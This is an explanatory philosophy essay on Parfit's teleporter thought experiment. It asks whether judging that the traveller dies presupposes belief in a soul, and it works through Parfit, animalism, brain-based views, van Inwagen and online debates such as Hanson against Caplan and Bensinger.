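# Souls, Bodies and the Teleporter: Does Denying Survival Presuppose Substance Dualism?

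## What is the teleporter case, and what are the main views of survival?

The teleporter case is a thought experiment about personal identity, in particular about what it takes for a person to go on existing. A machine scans someone's body, destroying it in the process, and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Philosophers disagree about whether the person who stepped in has travelled or died. Some argue that answering "died" makes sense only for people who believe in a soul, perhaps without realizing it.

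The best-known version comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A nervous traveller enters a cubicle on Earth, presses a green button and loses consciousness. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The machine sends the record by radio to Mars, where a replicator makes a brain and body exactly like the old ones out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller pressed the button, somebody wakes up in a cubicle on Mars, and it seems to him that only a moment has passed. He seems to remember the traveller's whole life up to pressing the button. He even has the cut on his upper lip from that morning's shave. If he went back to Earth, everyone who knew the traveller would take him for the same man.

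The original is the person who steps into the machine, and the replica is the person who steps out on Mars. Only information travels to Mars. Parfit calls this "simple" teletransportation, to distinguish it from a variant in which the scanner leaves the original alive.

Parfit's story assumes that all of a person's psychological features depend on the states of the cells in the brain and nervous system, so a replica with the right cells will also have the right memories and character. He states this assumption openly and allows that a reader could reject it. For someone who thinks that a soul carries memory and character, it is an open question what would come out of the cubicle on Mars.

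Readers who accept the set-up disagree about whether the traveller survives. Some regard the machine as merely the fastest way of travelling. Others think that pressing the button is a terrible mistake, because teleportation is "a way of dying". As Parfit reports in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, people who hold the second view often concede that it may not be quite as bad as ordinary death, since the replica can finish your book and look after your children. But they insist that the replica is someone else who happens to be exactly like you.

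The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that we can learn much from a machine nobody can build. He argued that asking what is "logically required" for someone to be the same person in unheard-of circumstances assumes that our words have more force than our past needs gave them. Parfit replies that the story prompts strong beliefs in most of us, and that these are beliefs about ourselves, in our ordinary lives as well as on trips to Mars. He also distinguishes cases that would break the laws of nature from cases that are only technically impossible, and he puts the teleporter in the second group. He thinks that technical impossibility doesn't matter if the aim is to find out what we believe.

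The puzzle is older than Parfit's machine. In 1775 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, worried by Joseph Priestley's materialism, asked in a letter to Lord Kames whether he would exist again if the materials of his brain were reassembled into an intelligent being long after his death. He also asked what to say if two or three such beings were formed from the one brain. Unlike Parfit's replica, Reid's beings reuse the old matter. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem came closer to the modern case in his 1957 book *Dialogs*, where a character named Hylas announces that people will one day achieve immortality, and that this follows from materialism. Lem himself concluded that even a complete atomic blueprint of a human being, with a device to rebuild the tissues from atoms, would not bring anyone back. Forty-six years after writing the book, he stood by that conclusion but admitted that he had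 not understood it at the time.

### Two kinds of sameness

If you own a paperback novel and a shop has another copy from the same printing, the two copies are *qualitatively identical*, which means exactly alike. They are two books, so they are not *numerically identical*, which means being one and the same thing. If you spill coffee on your copy, it is still numerically identical with the clean book you bought, but it is no longer qualitatively identical with it.

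The paperbacks also illustrate the difference between a *type* and a *token*. The novel is a type, a pattern of words that can appear in many places at once, and each printed copy is a token of it. If you burn your copy, the novel is unharmed, but your copy is gone, and the one in the shop would be a replacement for it.

The story stipulates that the original and the replica are qualitatively identical, but philosophers dispute whether they are numerically identical. Someone who thinks of a person as a type will tend to say that the person carries on in the replica, much as a novel carries on in a new printing, while someone who thinks of a person as a token will say that the particular thing reduced to ashes on Earth has ceased to exist. Parfit titles a section of his book "Am I a Token or a Type?"

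In everyday English, "the same person" can mean either kind of sameness. A woman who says that her husband is not the same person since the accident means that his character has changed, not that he has died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry, remarks like hers presuppose numerical identity, since only someone who still exists can have changed. The teleporter case instead raises the question of whether the original person still exists.

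### Three questions about the replica

People who argue about the teleporter often run together three questions:

1. Will the replica be conscious?
2. Will the replica be me?
3. Should I care about the replica's future in the way I care about my own?

Parfit's story assumes that the replica, which has a working human brain, is conscious. But being conscious doesn't settle whether the replica is you, since your neighbour is also conscious and is a different person. Asking the replica doesn't help either. It will be sure that it is you, but so would any duplicate with your apparent memories, rightly or wrongly. Parfit makes the general point that in cases like this we cannot show who someone is by finding out who he thinks he is.

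What we have reason to care about is a further question, which philosophers discuss under the heading of "what matters in survival". The natural view is that numerical identity matters, so I have a selfish reason to dread tomorrow's toothache only if the person with the toothache will be me. Parfit rejects this. He thinks what matters is that one's psychology continues, whatever the cause. He therefore holds that destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is strictly someone else. He also says that ordinary survival is about as bad as destruction and replication.

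On Parfit's view, one could say "this machine will end my existence" and still press the green button without much regret. Someone who says that the teleporter is death may mean that the replica will be another person, that the prospect is as bad as dying, or both.

### What survival might consist in

On the *bodily-continuity view*, a person survives only if the same body, organism or brain continues to exist. Some defenders hold that we are organisms and last as long as the organism does. The version that Parfit thinks best requires only that enough of the brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person. None of these versions requires the matter to stay the same. After fifty years of repairs, a wooden ship may have none of its original planks left and still be the same ship, because there was a ship in the harbour all along. The teleporter breaks this kind of continuity, because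 the scanner destroys the brain and for a while only a record of it exists. So on this view, the original seems to die and the replica seems to be somebody new.

The *psychological-continuity view* descends from John Locke, who suggested in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. Memory alone is not enough, because people forget things they did, so modern versions also count intentions, beliefs, desires and character. They also allow the links to be indirect. Parfit calls two days of a life *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many direct psychological links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of such strong connections. You may have few direct links with yourself of twenty years ago, but you are continuous with that earlier self if each day since is strongly connected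 with the day before.

The chain is needed because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Strong connectedness is not transitive, because connections are lost over the years, so identity cannot consist in strong connectedness alone.

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century have endorsed some version of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They disagree about the teleporter because they disagree about what must cause the continuity. If it must have its normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain, the replica is not the original. If any reliable cause will do, or any cause at all, the replica is the original, provided no one else is continuous with the original in the same way.

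Parfit calls both views *reductionist* about persons because they hold that a person's survival just consists in other, more particular facts about bodies and minds. He compares persons to nations. France exists, but its existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

On the *further-fact view*, by contrast, survival is a fact over and above physical and psychological continuity. You could know everything about the cells, the memories and the radio signal, and still not know whether you would wake up on Mars. Some who hold this view believe in a soul, and for them the outcome depends on where the soul goes. Others accept the further fact without believing in a soul or any other separate entity. Parfit reserves the label "Further Fact View" for this second group, but the wider use is more useful here because the question is whether survival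 needs a soul at all. The further-fact view alone implies no verdict on the teleporter. On this view, continuity of body and mind may be good evidence of survival, but it need not guarantee it.

### Physicalism and two kinds of dualism

The views above concern what it takes for a person to survive. Another question is what minds are, and the names of the standard answers to it will come up often.

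*Physicalism*, or materialism, is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or nothing over and above the physical. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 51 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism, compared with 22 percent for dualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) entry cites the survey.

*Substance dualism* is the view that the mind or self is an immaterial thing, traditionally called the soul, that is distinct from the body. Philosophers have used "substance" to mean either something that can exist by itself or a single unified thing that persists through time, not stuff or material. Plato and Descartes seem to have thought the soul was a substance in both senses, but something can be a substance in only one of them, and a few modern dualists believe in a unified immaterial mind without supposing that it could exist on its own.

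*Property dualism* is the more modest view that conscious experience involves non-physical properties, such as the way a pain feels. It does not require an immaterial thing that has those properties, so the pain might belong to an ordinary animal with an ordinary brain. Some writers also use the term for a kind of physicalism in which the dualism concerns only our vocabulary. On this view, no description in the language of physics could replace the word "pain", just as none could replace the word "hurricane", but every particular pain (a pain token) is still a physical event in the nervous system.

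These answers do not correspond one-to-one with the views of survival. A physicalist can hold that a person survives wherever the right psychology continues, whatever the cause, and can therefore believe that the original wakes up on Mars. Parfit calls the assumption that a physicalist must tie survival to the body natural but false.

The word "non-reductive" can lead to a similar mistake, because philosophers apply it to two different subjects. A non-reductionist about *persons* denies that survival consists in physical and psychological continuity. A non-reductive account of *consciousness* holds that consciousness cannot be reduced to physical facts or to functional facts, which concern what a state does rather than what it is made of. A view on one subject need not settle the other. The thinkers of the Abhidharma, an early Buddhist tradition, denied that any enduring self lies behind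 the world's fleeting events, but they were dualists of a sort, because they sorted those events into fundamentally mental and fundamentally physical kinds. Conversely, Parfit allows that a person might be a separately existing *physical* thing, of a kind that physics has not yet recognised. Someone who believed that would be a non-reductionist about persons but could still be a physicalist about everything.

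## Why is fear of the teleporter said to imply belief in a soul?

Some physicalists can step into the teleporter without worry. Some people go further and say that anyone who refuses can't be much of a physicalist. This accusation may mean either of two things. Parfit thought that most of us hold certain beliefs about our own survival that only something like a soul could justify, but he did not count the bare verdict "the replica isn't me" among them. In the popular version of the charge, thinking that the machine would kill you is enough to show that you believe in a soul, even if you say you don't.

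### Parfit's argument

Parfit sets out his version in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, starting from two theories of what a person is. Ego Theorists say your continued existence can only be the continued existence of a particular subject of experiences, or Ego. On their view, you can see the page and hear the wind at the same moment because one Ego has both experiences, and your childhood and old age belong to a single life for the same reason. In Descartes' version, the best known, the Ego is a soul.

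Bundle Theorists deny that the Ego exists. They think a life is a long series of thoughts, sensations and other mental events, held together by causal relations such as the one between an experience and a later memory of it. Thomas Reid objected, "I am not thought, I am not action, I am not feeling", and said he was something that thinks, acts and feels. A Bundle Theorist can accept this as a point about grammar, since our language requires us to ascribe thoughts to somebody, and still deny that this somebody is a separate thing from the brain, the body and the mental events. Parfit is a Bundle Theorist, and he credits the Buddha with being the first.

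Many people, if asked, would deny that there are separately existing Egos. Parfit thinks they nonetheless have beliefs about their own futures that "would only be justified if something like the Ego Theory was true". He uses the teleporter to reveal these beliefs.

In one thought experiment, each of a range of operations replaces some percentage of the cells in your brain and body with exact duplicates, all at once. The first operations replace one or two per cent of your cells, those in the middle replace forty or sixty, and those near the end replace ninety-nine. The last operation replaces every cell, and this is the teleporter. In every case, the person who wakes up is exactly like you.

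Most of us think that the question "Will that person be me?" must have a plain yes or no answer. It is hard to make sense of a fully conscious person who is half you, though you can imagine being half-conscious. Most of us also feel sure that you would survive losing one per cent of your cells, and that if none of your cells remained, the person who woke up would be a mere replica. Parfit supports the second judgement with a variant in which the machine makes the replica while you are still alive. You and the replica could then have a conversation, which makes it hard to believe that you are one person.

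Together these beliefs commit you to a sharp line between replacing 1 per cent of your cells, which you would survive, and replacing 100 per cent, which you would not. If it is either true or false that you would survive at each whole percentage in between, there must be some number k such that you would survive the replacement of k per cent but not of k + 1 per cent. Perhaps you would survive the replacement of 49 per cent, but if 50 per cent were replaced, somebody else would wake up. The same reasoning applies when the cases differ by a single cell.

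Parfit finds this critical percentage very implausible. He asks how a few cells could make such a difference, and says that nobody could ever discover what the percentage was, because in every case the person who wakes up will believe that he is you.

You could avoid the line by denying that the replica at the far end is somebody else, since you would then survive every operation in the range. Another series of cases in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, the Combined Spectrum, rules out this reply. Here the operations change the mind along with the body, until the person who wakes up has the body and mind of Greta Garbo. Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a set of teaching notes, reduces the puzzle to two claims that both seem true: no single tiny change makes the difference between survival and death, and yet the Garbo person is not you.

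Parfit avoids this problem by giving up the belief that there is always an answer to whether the person who wakes up is you. In the middle of the range, he says, this is an "empty question". He thinks "it will be you" and "it will only be your replica" describe the same outcome, although they sound like two outcomes, one of which must happen.

He draws a comparison with a club that meets for some years and then stops. Later, several people form a club with the same name and rules. We could know exactly what everyone did without deciding whether they revived the old club or started a new one just like it, and someone who insisted that there must be an answer would have misunderstood what clubs are. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, adds the case of a stereo system whose owner has replaced about half of the parts, where nobody worries about whether it is the same stereo.

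Parfit thinks that people are like this too. If you know what proportion of your cells will be replaced, and that the person who wakes up will be exactly like you in body and mind, then on his view you know everything about what will happen. Something could remain unknown only if there were some further thing and you were unsure where it would end up. He asks how there could be a real question about what will happen to you "unless you are a separately existing Ego".

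### What Parfit leaves alone

This argument does not show that the replica is you. Parfit says it is fairly clear that the replica is someone else in the variant he calls the Branch-Line Case, where the original lives on for a few days. For the ordinary teleporter, Parfit (1993) wrote in *The Indeterminacy of Identity* that "it is not determinately true that my Replica would be me". He was rejecting a suggestion from the philosopher Anthony Brueckner that Parfit's position would be stronger if he said that the replica was determinately him.

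So you can say that the replica isn't you without disagreeing with Parfit, provided you mean something modest. You might mean only that the replica's memories and character arrived by radio, when they would normally depend on the continued existence of your brain. Parfit attacks the belief that the replica's being someone else is a deep fact, that it must be completely true or not true at all, and that it matters more than anything else about your situation.

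He thinks most of us do believe this. When you object to the teleporter, he says, your complaint is that it won't get you to Mars, not that it causes psychological continuity in an unusual way.

In *A Response*, Parfit uses a crime to bring out the same belief. Suppose he did something terrible before he stepped into the scanner, and the police catch his replica, Backup. The judge gives Backup a life sentence because Backup has all the normal psychological connections with the criminal. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something Parfit did before Backup existed, and most of us would take his side. But Parfit says that on the reductionist view, the only reason Backup isn't the criminal is that the connections between them lack their normal cause, and that hardly seems enough to make him innocent. We think he is innocent because he isn't the man who did it. Parfit concludes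 that we take identity to be "a further fact, of a deep and simple kind".

The example is less decisive than it looks. A defender of the bodily-continuity view can say that Backup is innocent because another man's body, controlled by another man's brain, committed the crime. The phrase "the connections lack their normal cause" understates that difference. We may side with Backup because we believe in a deep further fact, or because we think it matters whose body committed the crime.

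### Borderline cases without a soul

A physicalist can accept nearly all of Parfit's reasoning about the range of operations and still refuse to press the button. Suppose she thinks that you survive as long as enough of your brain continues to exist. On this view, you live if the operation replaces one per cent of your cells and die if it replaces all of them, but because "enough" is vague, somewhere in between there is no fact about whether you survive.

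The Pomona College notes compare this with colour. Red paint stays red if you add a little yellow and becomes orange if you add a lot, passing through shades that are neither definitely red nor definitely not red. Those shades don't cast doubt on whether a ripe orange is orange. In the same way, the physicalist can admit a grey area in the middle of the range and still be quite sure, without believing in an Ego, that you don't survive the loss of every cell.

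Parfit can hardly object to the grey area, since he thinks reductionists about persons ought to accept that identity is sometimes indeterminate. But he disagrees with the physicalist about the teleporter, which he counts as an indeterminate case. He advises against choosing between bodily and psychological criteria of identity, as she has done.

Someone who has given up the belief that survival is all or nothing can still think that it matters enormously. In one of his arguments against caring about identity, Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting a person's two brain hemispheres into two different bodies. In 1993 he conceded that someone could accept this argument and still believe that it matters greatly whether psychological continuity has its normal cause. He mentioned the philosopher Peter Unger, who holds that what matters is the continued existence of enough of the brain to support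 minimal psychological functioning. Parfit disagreed with Unger, but he needed a separate argument to explain why.

Brueckner thought that grey areas bring back the problem they are supposed to solve. If there is a range of cases in which it is indeterminate whether you survive, there must be a last case before it in which you definitely survive and a first case after it in which you definitely don't. Parfit, who found one sharp line incredible, would then have to accept two. He answered, "I do not know how to solve this problem", but he was sure that it couldn't show that there are no borderline cases. That seems right, since the same puzzle arises for red paint, where no one takes it as a reason to posit a soul.

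The Pomona College notes raise a more personal worry, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, and admit to having no way past it. If it could be indeterminate whether I am the person who wakes up in a white room, then it could be indeterminate whether I see the white room. But it can't be indeterminate whether I see a white room, so it can't be indeterminate whether I am that person. The notes add, "Maybe I should believe in immaterial souls!"

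A reductionist will reply that somebody definitely sees the room, and that the only open question is whether to call him "me". This reply is coherent, but it is very hard to believe when the operation is tomorrow morning and the room might contain something painful. Parfit admits to this difficulty himself in *A Response*, writing, "When I forget the arguments, my belief in the further fact returns."

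Even if Williams is right that there must always be a definite answer about whether we survive, it doesn't follow that we have souls. Parfit says that determinate identity would require some special further fact, "such as the existence of a Cartesian Ego", and "such as" leaves room for other candidates. The converse is also disputed. *Parfit on Division*, a critical commentary on his work, questions his assumption that everyone who rejects reductionism must think that identity is always determinate. So Parfit has shown at most that the belief in a definite answer is true only if there is some further fact, not necessarily a soul, and the verdict "you die" doesn't depend on that belief.

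### The popular charge

People who make the popular charge skip all of this. For example, the Lost Coast Outpost's 2019 column *Growing Old Ungracefully Natural Born Dualists* offers the teleporter as a test for readers who aren't sure whether they are dualists. You walk into a booth in Eureka, California, and press a button. The machine scans your body, which disappears and then reappears, complete, in Rio de Janeiro. According to the column, a dualist hesitates, wondering what will happen to her "essence-soul-consciousness", while a non-dualist pushes the button because "Everything there is of me is material".

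The column leaves open whether the body in Rio is the old one or a new one made to match. Someone who ties survival to the body would ask that first. It is also odd to assume that dualists will hesitate, since a dualist might expect her soul to arrive in Rio with the body.

The reasoning behind the test seems to be roughly this:

1. The replica matches the original in every physical and psychological quality.
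2. If the original nevertheless dies, something other than those qualities has been lost.
3. Only the particular body or an immaterial soul could be that thing.
4. The particular body can't matter that much.
5. So what has been lost is a soul, and anyone who thinks that the original dies is assuming that there are souls.

The teleporter story assumes that the replica perfectly matches the original, though not every dualist will grant this. The claim that something else must have been lost is ambiguous. When your paperback burns, you lose that particular book, but it had no extra ingredient that the shop's copy lacks. Someone who thinks of a person as a token, meaning a particular individual rather than a type, will likewise resist any suggestion that the scanner must have failed to send a hidden component.

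The third step, that only a body or a soul could be missing, leaves out people who believe in a further fact about survival but not in souls. It also leaves out people who think survival depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness.

Most of the dispute is over the claim that the body can't matter that much. One of Parfit's cases supports it. As *Parfit on Division* retells it, a woman called Thelma has a brain disease, and her doctors can cure her by replacing every cell in her brain with a healthy duplicate, either all at once or in chunks over a long series of operations. Either way she ends up with the same new cells in the same arrangement. Yet a view that ties survival to the brain seems to imply that she dies if the doctors do it quickly and lives if they do it slowly. "Can this be the difference between life and death?" Parfit asks. *Parfit on Division* holds that brains do play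 some role in our ordinary rules for identity, but admits that the story is somewhat embarrassing.

Other people have thought that nothing matters more than the body. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial because they believe that if someone burnt them and scattered their ashes, even God could only make a replica of them, not bring them back to life. Although these people are religious, on Parfit's account they fear losing the body.

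The word "matter" is also ambiguous in this step. To say that sameness of body doesn't matter could mean that it has nothing to do with whether the replica is numerically identical with you, or that it is not worth caring about. Thelma's case may persuade you that the difference between the two treatments is not worth caring about. But you could then say that the quick treatment kills her and that her death, in this peculiar case, is no great loss. That position is close to Parfit's own, and it does not involve a soul. The popular argument depends on the claim about identity, but the examples in its favour mostly support the claim about what is worth caring about.

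### Hanson against Caplan

In November 2009 the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, who are close friends, had this argument on their blogs. They were discussing cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson didn't care whether he got a living body back, as long as his neurons were preserved well enough for someone to upload him into a computer. Caplan asked whether Hanson would survive if he were uploaded while he was still alive and somebody then blew his biological head off with a shotgun. Hanson replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller."

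Hanson's full answer, *Philosophy Kills*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, opens by suggesting that defective philosophies of mind are a leading cause of death. He argues that you are your parts and their relations. Your body constantly swaps parts with its surroundings, he says, and you don't notice because you only ever feel the signals your brain cells send one another. You wouldn't notice new parts that sent the same signals either, so he asks why you should care. He denies that your head contains anything else: "There is no mysterious other stuff there." He adds that any other stuff we did find would just be more stuff that sends signals, so on his view even a soul wouldn't help Caplan's case.

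Much of this rests on what you would notice, which is weak support. A reader of a later Econlib post by Caplan (2016) pointed out that nobody can experience the end of his own experience. You therefore wouldn't notice if the teleporter killed you, and the replica's confidence doesn't settle whether you survived.

Caplan replied in *A Philosophical Bet*, since reposted on his blog Bet On It. He defended what he called "dualist philosophy of mind", complaining that nothing in any physics textbook connects neurons firing with the plain fact that he feels pain, and that "you can't see pain through a microscope". He offered to bet Hanson that reading more hard science wouldn't change his mind.

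In this case, the man who refused the upload, Caplan, was a dualist. He had been one since at least 1992, when he wrote *Solving the Mind-Body Problem* as a term paper for the philosopher John Searle's class. In it, he argues that the mind is a separate, non-physical entity and says "I essentially am that mental entity". He rejects the label "substance dualism" because he thinks the mind could not exist without the brain that causes it, any more than a building could stand without its foundation. But he is a substance dualist on the broader definition, which requires only an immaterial thing distinct from the body.

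But his side of the quarrel depends surprisingly little on his dualism. His main argument against uploading is that neurology could show, at most, that thoughts and feelings require a biological brain, and that a simulated brain could no more think than it could put out a fire, as a real one could if you poured it on. This argument concerns whether the upload would be conscious, so it doesn't apply to the teleporter, whose replica has an ordinary brain made of cells.

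In the 2016 Econlib post, Caplan said that before using a teleporter he would want to know whether it moves his actual body or makes a copy out of new materials and destroys the original. Although he is an avowed dualist, he asks about his body. He may be treating the body as a stand-in for the soul, or he may mean the question literally. The literal question makes good sense on his own comparison, since an identical foundation on another site would support a different building. We can't tell from the exchange which reading is right.

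Not every objection to Hanson relied on dualism. In the comments on Econlib, Hanson said that if a hundred creatures woke up with all his present memories and feelings, "They are all me". The philosopher Pablo Stafforini replied with an argument from the logic of identity, which doesn't involve souls. If Hanson is A and Hanson is also B, then A is B, and whatever is true of A is true of B. But A may be thinking about broccoli while B is not. Stafforini suggested that Hanson say he *cares* about all these creatures and drop the claim that he *is* all of them.

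Each side in this debate readily accuses the other of dualism. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013) describes an attack by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller on the idea that we consist of information. Hauskeller accuses people who believe this of Cartesian substance dualism because, he says, they assume that the mind can leave the body. As stated, this accusation is also too quick, because someone can take persons to be patterns, as novels are, without thinking that a pattern is an immaterial thing with a mental life of its own.

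### Bensinger and his critics

In 2024 Rob Bensinger, a writer on the forum LessWrong, defended the popular charge at greater length. He imagines a teleporter that sends you from a room on Earth to an identical-looking room on a space station. Until you open the door, nothing in your brain depends on whether the machine has worked, and nothing there marks the brain as new. So if it makes a difference whether you or somebody else is having the experiences in that room, the difference must lie outside the brain, and Bensinger thinks only something outside physics could make it. He suspects that we are picturing a little observer in the head who watches our experiences and might get left behind on Earth.

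Bensinger also answers people who appeal to the body. They may say that an unbroken causal path connects you with the person who walks out of an ordinary doorway, and that the teleporter breaks this path. He replies that a causal path isn't part of a brain state either, so if it could determine whether your experiences continue, a purple hat appearing on Pluto could too. In his view, calling the path a "special kind of causal relationship" only makes a ghost sound scientific. If he is right, the appeal to the body is a belief in the soul under another name.

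The comparison with the hat seems unfair. A counterfeit banknote may match a genuine one atom for atom, with nothing inside either note to show which the mint printed, but where each was printed is still a physical fact. A brain's history is also a physical fact, and it concerns that brain, whereas a hat on Pluto doesn't. Bensinger can reply that history may settle what counts as money but can't settle what you will experience next. That is his real disagreement with believers in bodily continuity, and saying that there are no ghosts doesn't resolve it.

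Bensinger also disagrees with Parfit here, though both start by asking what fact you could be missing once you know everything about the brains involved. Parfit concludes that there may be no answer to whether the replica is you. Bensinger thinks you should expect to wake up at the destination and, if the machine made two copies, to have both sets of experiences.

Several of his critics were physicalists themselves. One commenter answered that you are a physical organism, that the organism is what lasts through time, and that the teleporter takes it apart. If you are your brain, destroying it kills you. Another pointed out that refuting Descartes doesn't show that a person is a computation that can run anywhere, because physicalists can reject both souls and that view.

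*What are the actual arguments in favor of computationalism*, a follow-up post on the same forum, criticizes Bensinger for repeatedly answering a physicalist critic as if the critic were a dualist with "a little ghost inside the machine". In the comments, one reader thought Bensinger was mostly right but called the forum's consensus "frankly poorly argued". Another thought it coherent to hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness while doubting that there is a personal identity for a teleporter to preserve.

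These critics give the destruction of the organism as the reason for their verdict. Bensinger may be right to suspect that they are deceiving themselves about their reasons. But to show that their real reason is a belief in souls, he would have to do more than point out that people who believe in souls reach the same verdict.

### What "implicitly assumes" could mean

Someone who says that fear of the teleporter implicitly assumes a soul could mean, most strictly, that the original's death *entails* a soul, so that "the original dies and there are no souls" is a contradiction. A single coherent view on which the original dies without having had a soul would refute this. The obvious candidate is the bodily-continuity view, and Parfit himself accepts that people who hold it would regard the teleporter as a way of dying. Anyone who defends the entailment has to show that this view is incoherent.

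A weaker claim is that only a soul could *justify* the fear. This could be true even if nobody believed in souls. Parfit makes his charge in this weaker sense, but about the belief in a deep, all-or-nothing fact, and with "something like the Ego Theory" in place of the soul. Consider a gambler who bets on red because the last five spins came up black. His bet would be reasonable only if the wheel had a memory, yet he would sincerely deny that it has one. Parfit thinks that most of us are in a similar position, so he can say that we may be convinced that the Ego Theory is false, or even senseless, and still be afraid.

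The third possible meaning is that a picture of the soul *causes* the fear. Bensinger's little observer in the head is one such proposal. Another is the suggestion in the Lost Coast Outpost column, which cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, that we are born dualists. In one experiment Bloom describes, most young children believed that a storybook mouse would still have feelings and desires after an alligator had eaten it. This doesn't obviously support the charge, because children who believe a mind can survive the body's death might also expect it to survive the scanner, and so might have little fear of teleporters.

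A causal claim needs evidence about actual people, such as surveys. Even if a belief has a silly origin, it can still be true. Anecdotes are inconclusive. One reader of Caplan's 2016 post on Econlib, who described himself as a "hard core materialist", said he wasn't sure he had ever met anyone who didn't believe that the transporter killed you.

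## Can a materialist say that you die because your body does not continue?

A materialist who thinks the teleporter kills you should be able to say what dies. The simplest answer is that you are an animal, and the animal dies. A narrower answer is that the scanner destroys your brain, and you can't outlast your brain. If either answer is coherent, a materialist can consistently say that the original dies and that there are no souls.

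### The animal in your chair

Eric Olson's *An Argument for Animalism* (2003) defends the simplest answer, *animalism*, which is the view that each of us is numerically identical with a human organism. Animalism allows that there might be people who are not animals, such as gods or angels. It also allows that we are more than animals, in the sense that Descartes was more than a philosopher because he was also a mathematician and a Frenchman. In the same way, an animal can also be a socialist or a mountaineer.

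Plato, Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant all denied that you are an animal, though the claim may sound too obvious to need defending. Olson guesses that nine out of ten philosophers now writing about personal identity either deny it or say things incompatible with it. Many of them are materialists. Some think, for example, that you are made of the same matter as an animal but are a different thing, because one could exist without the other.

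Olson's argument against them has three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. Therefore, you are that animal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Denying that there is an animal in your chair means denying that there are any organisms at all. A few philosophers hold views with this result. If nothing can survive the loss of a part, for example, what we call a cat is really a series of different lumps of matter, each lasting only until it gains or loses a particle. But such views also rule out most of the other things we might be.

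Someone could say instead that the animal exists but can't think. That would be odd, since it has a healthy human brain and a long education. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker has tried to explain it by arguing that mental states have characteristic causes and effects, which require a thinker to go wherever its psychology goes. Animals don't, so on his view they can't think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the best explanation on offer but "highly controversial", and notes that it threatens to imply that human organisms are zombies, physically just like conscious beings but with no consciousness.

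The remaining possibility is that you and the animal both think. Then there are two thinkers in your chair, and Olson's wife is married to both him and an animal. Defenders of this view reply that we count such closely related beings as one for everyday purposes, so she has only one husband. But you would also have trouble knowing which of the two you were. You may be sure that you are the person and not the animal, but the animal would mistakenly believe the same about itself on the same grounds.

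The philosopher Harold Noonan suggests in reply that the word "I" refers only to beings that persist through psychological continuity. When the animal says "I am a person", it is therefore talking about you, and what it says is true. But there are still two thinkers in the chair.

Olson says his argument establishes only what we are, not how long we last. To conclude that you die in the teleporter, we need a further claim about animals. He argues that mental continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a human animal to go on existing. It isn't necessary, because each of us began as an embryo with no mind and may end in a vegetative state. It isn't sufficient, because surgeons could in principle move the part of the brain that carries someone's memories into another head, and this would only move an organ from one animal to another. The animal that walked into the cubicle on Earth is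 now ash, and if Olson is right, the replica's memories don't make it that animal.

This reasoning does not involve a soul, and adding one would weaken it. If an immaterial thing did your thinking, the animal in your chair would no longer be the obvious candidate for being you.

Olson mentions the teleporter when he lists the alternatives to animalism. Students often suggest that a person is something like a computer program. "How else could you survive Star-Trek teletransportation?" he asks. But a program can run in many places at once, as a web browser does, so on this view there could be more than one of you. The students are treating a person as a type, but Olson thinks we are tokens.

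### The same brain

Many materialists doubt that the whole animal matters to your survival. You would still exist if you lost a leg or a kidney, or if a machine took over the work of your heart. They think you survive as long as enough of your brain does, because the brain is the organ you think with.

Peter Unger is the best-known defender of a view like this. He thinks that you survive only if your mental capacities continue and the brain that supports them continues too. He is not an animalist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the psychological-continuity theorists because of the first requirement. He and Shoemaker disagree about a case where a machine copies all the mental contents of your brain into somebody else's, erasing what was there before, and wipes your own brain as well. Shoemaker thinks that you could move to a new body in this way, but Unger doesn't.

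The teleporter does much the same thing, except that the receiving brain is new. Someone who agrees with Unger will say that you don't go to Mars, because the only brain that could have kept you in existence no longer exists. Other philosophers hold that you literally are a brain, or something like one, so on their view too the scanner destroys you.

Olson's argument is a problem for this last group, since the animal around the brain also seems to think. They can answer that an animal thinks only by having a part that thinks, just as a car is noisy because its engine is. Whether or not this answer works, everyone in this dispute believes that the scanner is fatal, and none of their views requires a soul.

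### Augustine's manuscript

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen is a difficult case for anyone who thinks materialists like these are secretly dualists. He is a Christian who hopes for life after death, and he doesn't believe in souls even though a soul would make that hope much easier to defend. In *Dualism And Materialism*, van Inwagen (1995) writes, "I seem to discover that I am a living animal". He can't make sense of property dualism either. He admits it is very hard to see how a material thing could feel pain, but says it is just as hard to see how an immaterial thing could.

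In *The Possibility of Resurrection* (1978), van Inwagen imagines a monastery whose monks claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They also say that Arian heretics burned it in 457 and that God recreated it the following year. Van Inwagen says that not even God could recreate the original. God could make a perfect copy, but it would have come into existence after Augustine died, so his hand would never have touched it.

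One of the monks then says that the manuscript was matter with a certain form, so God only had to gather the original atoms and put each one back where it had been. This would preserve more than Parfit's teleporter, which builds the replica from new matter. Van Inwagen still denies that the result is the manuscript Augustine wrote. The atoms in the ink are now where they are because God put them there, not because Augustine moved a pen across the page.

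He compares this to a child's house of blocks. Suppose you knock down the house your daughter built this morning and then rebuild it with every block exactly where she had it. If somebody asks whether this is the house she built, the answer is no, because you built this one.

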